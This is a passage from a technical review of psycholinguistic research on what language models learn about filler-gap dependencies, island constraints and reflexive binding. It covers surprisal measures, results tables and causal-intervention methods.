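- I know who John's talking to ____ is going to annoy ____ soon.

"John's talking to ____" is a subject, so the gap inside it is an island violation. Adding a gap after "annoy" makes the whole sentence acceptable, and linguists call the gap in the subject parasitic because it depends on the other one. Coordination has a similar exception, across-the-board movement, in which a gap in one half of a coordinate structure is fine if the other half has one too:

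- \*I know who John met ____ recently and is going to annoy you soon.
- I know who John met ____ recently and is going to annoy ____ soon.

A learner would reject the grammatical parasitic-gap sentence if it had concluded either that subjects can never contain gaps or that each filler takes exactly one gap.

Lan and colleagues used templates to generate 8,064 sets of parasitic-gap sentences and 6,624 sets of across-the-board sentences. They tested seven models: an LSTM and a transformer trained on about 8.6 million tokens of child-directed speech, an LSTM and a transformer trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, GPT-2, GPT-3, and GPT-j, which was trained on 402 billion tokens.

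Their simpler measure, direct preference, compares the two continuations after the shared beginning:

Δ = S(word that fills the gap) − S(word that shows there is a gap)

For the parasitic sentences above, the words are "you" and "soon". A model passes an item if Δ is above zero, meaning that it assigns lower surprisal to the grammatical "soon" than to the ungrammatical "you". No model did well. GPT-3 passed 40.9% of the parasitic-gap items and 71.6% of the across-the-board items. The highest scores among the other models were 18.1% on parasitic gaps (the Wikipedia LSTM) and 30.1% on across-the-board items (the transformer trained on child-directed speech). Both are far below 50%, so the other models usually assigned lower surprisal to the ungrammatical word.

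But a model might prefer "you" to "soon" after nearly any verb. Lan and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the difference-in-differences, which asks whether the preference for a gap is stronger when there is a filler:

Δ with "who" > Δ with "that"

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, give GPT-2's surprisals for one of these items:

| Sentence | Word measured | Surprisal (bits) |
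|---|---|---|
| \*I know who Bob's talking to ____ is about to bother you soon | you | 4.14 |
| I know who Bob's talking to ____ is about to bother ____ soon | soon | 22.98 |
| I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother you soon | you | 5.77 |
| \*I know that Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother ____ soon | soon | 23.34 |

With "who", Δ = 4.14 − 22.98 = −18.84 bits, so GPT-2 fails on direct preference by a large margin. With "that", Δ = 5.77 − 23.34 = −17.57 bits. The difference-in-differences is −18.84 − (−17.57) = −1.27 bits, so GPT-2 also fails on this measure, but narrowly.

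This subtraction can be reordered to give the wh-licensing interaction from the earlier experiments: (4.14 − 5.77) − (22.98 − 23.34) = −1.63 + 0.36 = −1.27. The failure comes from "you", which "who" made less surprising by 1.63 bits when it should have made it more surprising. "Who" did make "soon" less surprising, as it should, by 0.36 bits.

On this measure, a model whose preference was unrelated to the filler would score about 50%. Scores rose for every model except the LSTM trained on child-directed speech, but only GPT-3 and GPT-j did convincingly well. GPT-2 scored 68.8% on parasitic gaps. Lan and colleagues use an estimate that GPT-2's training text amounts to 730 years of what a child hears. GPT-3 and GPT-j were trained on far more.

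### Adding examples to the training text

The models may have failed because of their training text, or because they can't learn these patterns from any text. Lan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by retraining the Wikipedia transformer on the same Wikipedia text plus 200 generated sentences. The added sentences were simpler than the test items, and a typical one was "I know who John's attitude towards upset yesterday", which has no phrase like "is going to" before the second verb.

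| Wikipedia transformer, % of items passed | Original text | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, direct preference | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Parasitic gaps, difference-in-differences | 14.4 | 65.5 |
| Across-the-board, direct preference | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Across-the-board, difference-in-differences | 56.7 | 97.2 |

The improvement is striking for so little text, and it means the network could learn more than it had from Wikipedia. Lan and colleagues take it as tentative evidence that ordinary text is too poor in these constructions for a learner with no linguistic biases to learn them. They acknowledge that Wikipedia might contain less direct evidence that a better learner could use. They also trained the enriched model from only one random starting point. On parasitic gaps, the extra sentences taught the model that fillers matter, but it still scored only 5.3% on direct preference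 for the right sentence.

### Comparing "who" with "that"

Pistotti and colleagues think the measures caused much of GPT-2's failure. Across the 8,064 parasitic-gap items, the word showing a gap was on average about 11.5 bits more surprising than the word filling it, probably in large part because "soon" is much rarer than "you". Direct preference can't separate this difference in word frequency from the effect of grammar. The difference-in-differences removes some of it, but the "that" sentences also replace the first gap with a name, so two things change at once.

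They went back to comparing the same word after "who" and after "that", as in the 2024 experiments. This takes eight versions of each sentence, because the filler, the gap in the subject and the gap in the main clause can each be present or absent. Lan and colleagues' sets have only four of the eight, so the item about Bob can't be scored this way. Pistotti and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5, write 40 new items, checked them by hand and kept 33. GPT-2's average wh-effects, in bits, were:

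| Gaps | Example, continuing from "The investigators know who" | Wh-effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both | the story about ____ is likely to damage ____ severely | −2.61 |
| Main clause only | the story about the politician is likely to damage ____ severely | −3.50 |
| Subject only | \*the story about ____ is likely to damage the campaign severely | +1.32 |
| Neither | \*the story about the politician is likely to damage the campaign severely | +4.22 |

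All four effects are significant and in the direction expected if GPT-2 links fillers to gaps. "Who" makes the words after a main-clause gap less surprising and an object in the gap's place more surprising. Pistotti and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of how gaps are licensed, even in sentences with parasitic gaps.

The comparisons don't support so strong a conclusion. The "that" version of the first sentence has two gaps and no filler, so a model that had learned only that gaps need fillers would pass. The second and fourth rows test the ordinary dependency. Parasitic gaps are distinctive because the first sentence is grammatical and the third is ungrammatical, and no comparison between "who" and "that" tests those two sentences against each other.

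The third row comes closest to testing this. "Who" still needs a gap after "damage", whether or not the subject already contains one, so "the campaign" should be about as unwelcome in the third row as in the fourth. Instead the effect falls from 4.22 bits to 1.32. GPT-2 seems to have treated the gap in the subject as having mostly satisfied "who", as if one filler went with one gap. (The comparison is rough, because the "that" sentence with a gap in its subject is already ungrammatical before "the campaign".)

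Pistotti and colleagues also ran Lan and colleagues' two measures on the new sentences. GPT-2's direct-preference score rose from 5.6% to 51.5%, and its difference-in-differences score rose from 68.8% to 87.9%. Pistotti and colleagues attribute this to better sentences, with clearer examples of parasitic gaps and fewer ambiguities. Some of the rise may come from the number of words filling the gap. They add up surprisal over all of these words, and "the campaign" has two words where "you" has one, which raises the total for the ungrammatical version whatever the model has learned about gaps.

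The 87.9% result is good evidence that a filler still affects GPT-2's expectations in these sentences, so the original items made the model look worse than it is. GPT-2 was at chance when choosing between a parasitic gap and an island violation, but because of the word-frequency problem, this score can't show that it lacks the distinction. Nobody has yet run the eight-version test on the other six models, most of which did worse than GPT-2 on the original items.

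People's judgments about the exceptions also vary. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of how transformers block gaps in coordinate structures, notes that people accept some gaps in one half of such a structure, depending on the words in it.

### Islands in Norwegian and Dutch

Languages differ in which structures are islands, and these differences offer another way to test whether a model has learned a constraint or just has difficulty with complex sentences. English speakers reject "That was the book that I wondered whether he had read ____", but Norwegian speakers accept the equivalent, "Det var boka som jeg lurte på om han hadde lest ____". The embedded question is about as complex in both languages, so if its complexity weakens a model's link between filler and gap, it should do so in Norwegian as well. A model that has learned each language's rules should rule out the gap only in English.

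Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues, in *Neural Networks Can Learn Patterns of Island-insensitivity in Norwegian*, found that recurrent networks could learn to allow gaps where Norwegian allows them and English doesn't. *Learning filler-gap dependencies with neural language models* (Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues, 2025) then compared the two languages directly. It used an LSTM and a small GPT-2-style transformer for each language, trained on 90 million tokens of English Wikipedia or 113 million of Norwegian.

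In some experiments the models captured the difference between the languages. In others they generalized more narrowly than people do, or too broadly, treating some island violations as possible in English. Kobzeva and colleagues conclude that current evidence doesn't support the claim that models can learn these constraints without biases specific to language.

Dutch is a harder case for the models. Suijkerbuijk, de Swart and Frank, in *The Learnability of the Wh-Island Constraint in Dutch*, had Dutch speakers judge sentences with gaps in embedded questions and found them clearly sensitive to the violations. An LSTM tested on the same sentences did not recognize the islands and did not block the expectation of a gap inside them. Suijkerbuijk, Frank and de Swart, in *The 'human-like' learnability of the wh- and coordination island constraints*, report the same difference between people and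 models for Dutch coordination islands. *The success of Neural Language Models on syntactic island effects* reports tests of people and models in the same set-up in English and Dutch, in which the models captured wh-islands in English but not in Dutch.

The Dutch failures count against the difficulty explanation, since a network that lost track of fillers in any embedded question would have seemed to respect the island. They also show that a model trained to predict the next word doesn't reliably learn a constraint that speakers of the language have. English may offer unusually helpful evidence about wh-islands, or the Dutch models may have had too little text. These two explanations lead to different predictions about a larger Dutch model.

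## Whether models use one rule for different filler-gap constructions

Most of the experiments described so far used embedded questions such as "I know what the lion devoured", but English has many other filler-gap constructions. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, compared seven constructions, including two kinds of embedded question. They also counted how often the constructions occur in 16,622 sentences from the web, combining the two kinds of embedded question.

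| Construction | With a filler and a gap | Without | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked ____. | I know that the man liked him. | 308 |
| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked ____. | I wonder if the man liked him. | (same 308) |
| Direct question | Who did the man like ____? | Did the man like him? | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked ____ was… | The boy and the man liked him. | 504 |
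| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked ____. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked ____ was… | That the man liked it… | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked ____. | Actually, the man liked the boy. | 6 |

Most grammatical theories treat the link between filler and gap as the same in all of these constructions, partly because the same restrictions apply. A relative clause is an island for a cleft ("\*It is these snacks that Mary bought the bag that carried ____ today") just as it is for an embedded question. A learner with one rule for all of them could apply it to topicalization without needing many examples of that construction.

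But a language model could pass a test on every row of the table without having such a rule. It might learn from clefts that an object tends to be missing after "It was the boy that the man liked", and learn separately from questions that an object tends to be missing after "I know who the man liked". Given enough text, seven separately learned patterns would produce much the same surprisals as one rule. Wilcox and colleagues couldn't distinguish these possibilities in 2018 because they tested only embedded questions. When Ozaki and colleagues tested LSTMs on more constructions in 2022, the models did better on the more frequent ones, as we would expect if they learned each construction separately. But a model with one rule might also take longer to learn that the rule applies to a rare construction.

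### Training on one construction and testing on another

If a model uses one rule for all filler-gap constructions, a little extra training on one construction should help with the others. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel tested this in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize* (2020), using five LSTMs trained on 80 million tokens of Wikipedia. They trained each model further for a single pass on 15 sentences of one type, then measured how much the average surprisal per word fell on 25 test sentences. Surprisal can fall further on sentences where it starts high, so they subtracted the part of the drop that the starting surprisal predicted.

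Some of Bhattacharya and van Schijndel's sentences were acceptable ("Who is it probable that Bill likes?") and others violated island constraints ("What did she eat her hat because they announced?"). Training on either group lowered surprisal on the other by more than training on scrambled sentences did. The effects were around 1.5 bits. The researchers take an apparent filler to be the only thing the two groups share, so they conclude that the models had a general representation of the existence of a filler-gap dependency.

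Nearly all the sentences are questions that begin with a word like "what" or "who", usually followed by an auxiliary verb. Scrambling destroys this pattern too, so the models may have learned partly to expect more questions of this form. The result also doesn't show whether training on questions would help with clefts.

They found no evidence that the models shared anything more specific. They tested four constraints that syntacticians have proposed to explain which gaps are acceptable across constructions. Practice transferred less between sentences that violated subjacency, which requires certain positions between filler and gap to be free, than between unrelated filler-gap sentences. For two constraints on where a gap can be, practice transferred better between sentences that obeyed the constraint and sentences that violated it than within either group.

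The remaining case is D-linking, the use of phrases like "which book", which make some island violations more acceptable to people. Sentences with such phrases did help the models with one another, but the shared word "which" could explain this. They also had higher surprisal than the versions with "what", the opposite of the human pattern.

In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Katherine Howitt and three colleagues retrained the earlier experiments' Wikipedia LSTM on its original text, about three million sentences, plus 864 new ones. Half of the new sentences were clefts with a gap ("It is these snacks that Mary bought today") and half were similar sentences with neither filler nor gap ("It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today"). The researchers then tested the model on embedded questions, clefts, topicalization and tough-movement ("These snacks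 are tough to buy here").

Training on the added clefts made little difference. The interaction between filler and gap rose from 3.62 to 3.82 for embedded questions and from 3.79 to 4.09 for clefts. For topicalization, it had the wrong sign both before and after the extra training. Results for tough-movement got worse, because the filler now lowered surprisal at a gap inside an island about as much as at a permitted gap.

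Howitt and colleagues then added 864 topicalization sentences instead. The model learned that a filler makes a gap less surprising, but not that it makes an object more surprising. "The cheese" was still less surprising in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week". The added sentences seem to have weakened the interaction for clefts, which fell to 2.44, and strengthened the one for embedded questions, which rose to 4.51.

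Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction piecemeal, and that a model of human learning needs biases specific to language. The evidence for piecemeal learning is decent but incomplete. Before the retraining, the LSTM already linked fillers to gaps in embedded questions, clefts and tough-movement, so only topicalization had much room to benefit from the clefts. Topicalization remained half-learned even after direct examples, which suggests that it was hard for this network for some other reason. The damage to islands in tough-movement is better evidence against one rule, because a learner with a single rule shouldn't lose an island constraint in one construction by seeing good examples of another.

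### Swapping activations between sentences

Retraining tests how a model learns. Researchers can also test how a trained model processes a sentence by changing one of its internal vectors partway through and seeing whether its prediction changes. This helps show whether the model uses the information in that vector, whereas the probes described earlier can find information that the model never uses.

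Boguraev and colleagues did this with three transformers from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The method, distributed alignment search, works on a pair of sentences:

1. Run the model on the source sentence, "I know who the man liked", and save its vector *s* at one word and one layer. Here the model should predict a full stop.
2. Run it on the base sentence, "I know that the man liked", up to the same word and layer, where it has the vector *b*. Here it should predict "him".
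3. Replace only the part of *b* that lies along a chosen direction *a* with the corresponding part of *s*, and leave the rest of *b* alone.
4. Let the model finish its computation from the altered vector and check whether it now predicts the full stop.

With *a* as a vector of length 1, the swap in the third step is:

new *b* = *b* + (*s* · *a* − *b* · *a*) *a*

If the vectors had only two numbers, with *s* = (3, 1), *b* = (−2, 5) and *a* = (1, 0), the altered vector would be (3, 5), which takes its first number from the "who" sentence and its second from the "that" sentence. The model's real vectors have far more numbers, and nobody knows the right direction in advance, so the researchers find it by training. They keep the model fixed and adjust *a* until the swap produces the source sentence's prediction as reliably as possible.

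They score the swap by how far it moves the odds:

ODDS = log [ P(him) / P(.) before × P(.) / P(him) after ]

If "him" is ten times as likely as the full stop before the swap and a tenth as likely afterwards, the score is log(10 × 10), or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. If the swap doesn't change the ratio of the two probabilities, the score is 0.

To test for a shared rule, Boguraev and colleagues learned the direction from six constructions and used it on the seventh. They also tried it on two kinds of control sentence. One tested subject-verb agreement. The other had no filler, but ended in a full stop after verbs like "ran" and in "him" after verbs like "liked", which need an object. A direction that only meant "a full stop comes next" should work on these sentences too.

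The swaps worked much better on the held-out constructions than on either control. The coefficients of their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model imply these average scores, taking the best layer at each word:

| Test sentences | Swap at the filler | Swap at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction held out, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
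| Construction in training, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Construction held out, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Animacy here means whether the filler stands for a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), which doesn't affect the grammar of the gap. At the verb, just before the model has to predict a gap or an object, a direction learned from other constructions does nearly as well as one trained on the construction itself. At the filler, it does about half as well. So the model's representations of the constructions seem to differ partly at the filler and converge by the verb.

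At both words, switching from people to things reduces transfer more than switching constructions does. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in psycholinguistics, where a sentence structure carries over more strongly between sentences that share words. Some of the drop may also come from the answers, since the object pronoun changes from "him" to "it".

Frequent constructions tended to transfer to rare ones, as they would if the model reused its processing of common constructions for less common ones. But relative clauses, the most frequent, transferred poorly to the others, and there was little transfer to topicalization, one of the rarest. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the others. That is plausible, but with two exceptions among seven constructions, the link to frequency is weak.

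They also applied directions from one-clause sentences to sentences like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The swap worked up to "the nurse", mostly failed around "said", and recovered by "liked". If the rule ignored distance, the swap should have worked throughout the sentence. It probably failed around "said" because a verb like that never appears at that position in the one-clause sentences.

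Transfer may be partial because the model combines a general signal that a filler is waiting for a gap with details about each construction. Or it might have several separate signals that point in similar directions, so that a swap along one partly affects the others. Boguraev and colleagues add that people's rules may be fuzzy too, in which case imperfect transfer wouldn't distinguish models from speakers. The near-complete transfer at the verb favours a general signal, but not a fully abstract one, because transfer weakens when "who" becomes "what".

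### Doubts about the method

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka object that trained directions can overfit to quirks of their training sentences. In their tests, learned directions failed to generalize to sentences with entirely new vocabulary. They therefore relied on activation patching, which swaps a component's whole activation and can't overfit in this way because it needs no training.

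Patching also supported the main point, that the constructions share a mechanism. Across all seven, the same few components of a Pythia model with about a billion parameters carried information from the filler to the verb. These were mainly three attention heads, small units that copy information from earlier words to the current one. The same three heads stood out in 20 natural sentences, and Kumon and Yanaka found a similar pattern in larger Pythia models and in two Gemma 3 models. Negative polarity items like "any" showed no such common mechanism, so the method doesn't find sharing everywhere.

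They then multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5. The model's accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap pairs rose, or stayed the same where it was already near the ceiling. This included pairs with gaps in positions they hadn't used to find the heads. But accuracy also rose on subject-verb agreement across a distractor, so the heads may connect distant words in general. A component shared by several filler-gap constructions therefore isn't necessarily a rule about fillers and gaps.

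Pythia's developers saved copies of the model during training, which show when the sharing appears. The effect of patching was close to its final size by step 4,000 of 143,000 in embedded questions, but was still below its final size at step 10,000 in pseudo-clefts. The constructions ended up with a common mechanism but reached it at different times, which may help reconcile these results with Howitt and colleagues' failure to find transfer in a small LSTM.

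In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned directions for embedded questions in one language and applied them in others, using four multilingual models. The directions transferred to embedded questions in other languages significantly better than to control sentences, and transferred better between languages with similar syntax. They still transferred when the researchers replaced the answer words with new grammatical ones, so overfitting to particular answers is a less likely explanation. However, this is evidence of sharing between different languages' versions of one construction, not between different constructions.

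### Transfer with 100 million words of training

Pythia models learned from far more text than any child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of swap on a model with the design of the smallest GPT-2, trained on about 100 million words of material such as child-directed speech, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia. They compared direct questions, which are common, with topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children. After 100 million tokens, the average scores at the best layer were:

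| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Directions learned from topicalization had about 74% as much effect on questions as directions learned from questions did. Directions learned from questions had only about 63% as much effect on topicalization as directions learned from topicalization did. Desai and Nair had predicted the reverse, because they expected the model to handle topicalization, the rarer construction, with the mechanism it learned for questions. They suggest that heavy exposure to questions may have made the model's representation of them specialized.

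Even the smaller transfer score, 6.21, is well above zero, so the model used some shared mechanism across constructions. It developed slowly, with scores of about 0.8 after a million tokens and 3 after ten million, and strong effects only after about 50 million. Desai and Nair conclude that the model needed much more input than children do, and that its representations stayed partly specific to each construction. They didn't test whether the learned signal respects islands, and they acknowledge that punctuation may have influenced the scores, since the expected answers included full stops and question marks.

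### Does an island block the same mechanism?

If a model has one mechanism for linking fillers to gaps, an island constraint might work by shutting that mechanism off. Coordinated verb phrases are a good place to look, because people accept some gaps in them and reject others. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald used 33 such phrases from an earlier study, in which about 20 people had rated each one as a direct question on a scale from 1 to 7. They turned the questions into embedded ones and measured the wh-licensing interaction in 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Some examples:

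| Continuing from "I know what she" | Human rating | Interaction in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw ____ | 6.29 | 6.75 |
| drove to the market and bought ____ | 5.24 | 4.29 |
| cooked dinner and read ____ | 2.76 | 0.51 |
| baked cookies and won ____ | 2.16 | 0.83 |
| picked strawberries and wrote ____ | 1.89 | 0.37 |

The correlation between people's ratings and the models' interactions ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. The models therefore captured much of the variation in what people accept, which a rule that always bans gaps in one half of a coordination would miss.

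Boguraev and Mahowald then learned directions in three smaller models (GPT-2, a Pythia model and a Qwen2 model) from ordinary embedded questions like "I saw what she got", and applied them to the coordinated phrases. The stronger a model's interaction for a phrase, the better the swap worked, so gaps that the model allows in a coordination appear to use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism.

The low transfer to the bad phrases is harder to interpret. When a real "what" barely changes the model's prediction after "baked cookies and won", an artificial copy of its signal shouldn't change it much either, whether the island blocked the usual mechanism or the model never used it.

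To test this, they next learned a direction that distinguishes good coordinations from bad ones. They then took the value along that direction from a good sentence, "I saw what she looked down and saw", and put it into a bad one, "I saw what she baked cookies and won". This made the model more likely to predict a gap in the bad sentence, which suggests that the information about "what" was still available but something had kept it from taking effect. The direction also worked on phrases left out of training, and phrases with intermediate interactions tended to fall at intermediate points along it. Partial transfer matches human behaviour here, since people's ratings are also graded.

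The mechanism that blocks filler-gap links into islands seems to be separate from the one that forms the links. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the three attention heads they studied, accuracy improved on ordinary filler-gap pairs but not noticeably on BLiMP's island pairs.

It is less clear what triggers the blocking. Boguraev and Mahowald ran 100,000 snippets from old books through GPT-2 and measured where each one fell along the direction at the word "and". Phrases like "crept up and stolen", where "and" joins steps in one event, fell near the good coordinations, while lists like "meat and bread" fell near the bad ones. They propose that the model represents "and" differently in the two cases. A simpler cue could produce the same pattern, though. The good coordinations tend to begin with verbs that take no object, like "went" and "looked", and a basic classifier given only the meanings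 of the words in the first verb phrase correctly sorted all 16 of the phrases used to learn the direction.

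## Why early tests found failure on reflexives

Two 2018 studies concluded that LSTMs had not learned which nouns a reflexive can refer to. Marvin and Linzen tested reflexives alongside subject-verb agreement. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018) used the same Google and Wikipedia LSTMs as the first filler-gap experiments. A later reanalysis found that the models had learned more than these tests showed, but they still did badly when a relative clause came between a reflexive and its antecedent.

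### Marvin and Linzen's results

Marvin and Linzen tested reflexives in three constructions, one of which has a sentential complement, a clause that serves as the object of a verb like "thought". The scores are in per cent correct, and guessing gives 50%:

| Construction | Example | LSTM | Multi-task | 5-gram | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The senators embarrassed themselves/\*herself | 83 | 86 | 50 | 96 |
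| In a sentential complement | The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself/\*themselves | 86 | 83 | 50 | 91 |
| Across a relative clause | The manager that the architects like doubted himself/\*themselves | 55 | 56 | 50 | 87 |

The LSTM's 83% on simple reflexives was unexpected, because these sentences have only one noun before the reflexive. The same model scored 94% on simple subject-verb agreement, while people scored 96% on both. The multi-task model's extra training on grammatical categories helped a good deal with agreement but made almost no difference to reflexives.

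Much of the failure came from the word "herself". On simple reflexives, the multi-task model scored 49% on "herself" but 100% on "himself" and "themselves". Marvin and Linzen suggested two explanations. The model may have learned less about "herself" being singular because the word is rarer than the other two, or it may have picked up a gender bias that made "herself" improbable after words like "surgeon".

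The relative clauses caused a different problem, which shows up when the scores are split by whether each noun was singular or plural:

| Example | LSTM | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|
| The author that the security guard likes injured himself/\*themselves | 82 | 75 |
| The author that the security guards like injured himself/\*themselves | 10 | 9 |
| The authors that the security guard likes injured themselves/\*himself | 33 | 45 |
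| The authors that the security guards like injured themselves/\*himself | 93 | 94 |

A model that always made the reflexive agree with the nearest noun would score 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%. Both models came fairly close to that pattern, as the LSTM had on agreement across a relative clause. The models may have done much better on sentential complements because the nearest noun there is the correct antecedent ("the pilot" in "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself").

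### Lumberjacks and hairdressers

Futrell and colleagues tested gender instead of number. They chose 30 professions that employ mostly men or mostly women, according to US government statistics, and first checked whether the models had learned the stereotypes. The Google LSTM had, since it assigned higher surprisal to "himself" than to "herself" after "The hairdresser washed", and the reverse after "The lumberjack cut". The Wikipedia LSTM showed no reliable effect, so they left it out of the main experiment.

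The main experiment added a second profession inside a relative clause, where it can't be the antecedent:

- The lumberjack who is related to the soldier cut himself.
- The lumberjack who is related to the hairdresser cut himself.
- The lumberjack who is related to the soldier cut herself.
- The lumberjack who is related to the hairdresser cut herself.

If the model had learned Principle A, the surprisal of the reflexive should have depended on "lumberjack" and not on the other noun. But when the subject's stereotype didn't match the reflexive, a matching noun in the relative clause, such as "hairdresser" for "herself", lowered surprisal significantly, and by as much as a matching subject did. Futrell and colleagues contrasted this with experiments in which people did not consider nouns in that position as antecedents, and concluded that the model had not learned the structural conditions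 on reflexives.

### Rare pronouns

Hu, Chen and Levy argued in 2020 that these results might underestimate the models. Their first objection was that both studies compared different pronouns after the same context, although some of those pronouns are much more common than others. They counted the pronouns in the text that each model had learned from. The last column below converts their counts into bits:

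| Training text | Models | "themselves" | "himself" | "herself" | Head start of "himself" over "herself" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 90 million words | Wikipedia LSTM | 10,000 | 17,000 | 4,000 | 2.1 bits |
| News, about a billion words | Google LSTM | 103,000 | 124,000 | 34,000 | 1.9 bits |
| Wikipedia, 103 million words | Transformer-XL | 9,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 2.0 bits |
| Parsed news, about a million words | Two small models | 114 | 95 | 12 | 3.0 bits |

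In the first row, "himself" is 17,000 / 4,000 = 4.25 times as common as "herself", and log₂ 4.25 is about 2.1. A model that knew only these frequencies would give "himself" a surprisal of about 12.4 bits and "herself" about 14.5. Now suppose the model has learned something about the context, so that a female antecedent lowers the surprisal of "herself" by 1.5 bits and leaves "himself" where it was:

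| Surprisal in bits | "himself" | "herself" |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the context | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| After a female antecedent | 12.4 | 13.0 |

The model fails when the test compares the two pronouns after the female antecedent, because "himself" is more probable by 0.6 bits. With the same knowledge, it passes by 1.5 bits when the test compares "herself" with and without the female antecedent.

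Marvin and Linzen tested number, so they compared "himself" and "herself" with "themselves", never with each other. "Themselves" is 2.5 times as common as "herself" in Wikipedia, which gives it an advantage of 1.3 bits in a sentence like "The surgeon hurt herself". "Himself" has an advantage of about 0.8 bits over "themselves". These differences are consistent with the multi-task model's scores of 49% on "herself" and 100% on "himself".

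Frequency doesn't explain everything, though. "Themselves" is less common than "himself", yet the LSTM chose correctly 99% of the time when the only preceding noun was plural. Frequency also can't explain the nearest-noun pattern. The LSTM's score on "themselves" fell from 93% to 33% when the distractor changed from plural ("the security guards like") to singular ("the security guard likes"), even though the two competing pronouns and their frequencies stayed the same.

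Frequency is also less of a concern for Futrell and colleagues' result, since they compared average surprisals instead of counting which pronoun was more probable. If their nouns were evenly split between male and female stereotypes, each pronoun matched the stereotype equally often, and the effect of its frequency would cancel out of the average.

One can reasonably object to treating frequency as a flaw in the test. After "The surgeon hurt", a model with a firm grasp of agreement should make "themselves" so improbable that a 1.3-bit advantage wouldn't matter. Marvin and Linzen similarly think that a model that captures grammar well shouldn't need corrections for word frequency. (They tried one, and it did not significantly improve the overall results.) Hu and colleagues answer that the standard depends on the purpose. Engineers who want a model that behaves like a person can reasonably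 demand success even on rare words and crude tests, but scientists studying what a model can learn from text should use a test that can detect weak knowledge.

### Stereotyped nouns

Hu and colleagues also objected to the nouns. Both 2018 studies used professions, and Hu and colleagues counted 11 stereotypically male nouns among the 12 in Marvin and Linzen's materials. Nouns like "lumberjack" have no grammatical gender, so none of Futrell and colleagues' sentences was ungrammatical, and so their test measured whether a noun's stereotype affected the reflexive only when the noun was in a position to be its antecedent.

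That is still informative, because a speaker who follows Principle A has little reason to let a hairdresser in a relative clause affect the choice of reflexive. But the model may also have learned that female-associated words tend to appear near each other, which can raise the probability of "herself" whether or not the model treats the hairdresser as a possible antecedent.

Nouns stereotyped as male cause another problem in number tests. "The banker hurt herself" is the grammatical sentence in its pair, but the stereotype and the rarity of "herself" both lower its probability.

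Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a male default in the Wikipedia LSTM. They studied ordinary pronouns in sentences like "The father likes the woman, because he/she", using a method that separates the contributions of particular words to a prediction from the contribution of the model's built-in constants. One of these constants is a fixed score added to each word regardless of context. It was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which makes "he" about five times as probable before the context has any effect. "He" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text.

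Clear evidence could overcome this default. The model preferred "he" in only 1.2% of sentences when both people were female by definition, such as a bride and a mother, but in 84.6% when both had stereotypically female jobs. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model predicts a female pronoun only when it has enough explicit evidence, which female stereotypes did not provide. This fits Futrell and colleagues' failure to find a reliable stereotype effect in the same LSTM. The result also suggests that a fair test of "herself" needs nouns like "mother".

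### Keeping the reflexive fixed

Hu and colleagues designed new tests to deal with both problems. They removed the head start by keeping the reflexive fixed and varying its context, and they replaced the professions with ten common nouns whose meaning includes gender, five female and five male, such as "mother" and "man". For a relative clause and "herself", the three conditions look like this:

- Baseline: The mother that the girl liked saw herself.
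- Distractor: The mother that the girls liked saw herself.
- Ungrammatical: \*The mothers that the girl liked saw herself.

A model passes an item if "herself" is least probable in the ungrammatical one of its three sentences, so chance accuracy is 33%. Hu and colleagues tested number because English marks number more often than gender and LSTMs had already done well on subject-verb agreement.

The early tests used three constructions because Principle A requires a reflexive's antecedent to be in the same clause and to c-command it. In a sentential complement ("The mothers said that the girl saw herself"), both nouns c-command the reflexive, but only "the girl" is in the same clause, so the construction tests locality. In a prepositional phrase ("The mother near the girls saw herself"), both nouns are in the same clause as the reflexive, but only "the mother" c-commands it, so the construction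 tests c-command. In a relative clause, the distractor fails both conditions.

It helps to work out how some simple strategies would score, in per cent, under this system:

| Strategy | Sentential complement | Relative clause or prepositional phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the nouns | 33 | 33 |
| Agree with the nearest noun | 100 | 0 |
| Agree with the first noun | 0 | 100 |
| Prefer contexts with more matching nouns, wherever they are | 50 | 50 |

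The baseline has two matching nouns, and the other two conditions have one each. A model that only counts matching nouns always ranks the baseline first and guesses between the other two, which gives it 50%. So a score of 45% or 50%, though above chance, is not evidence that the model knows which noun has to match. But a model that does well on all three constructions can't be relying on either the first noun or the nearest one.

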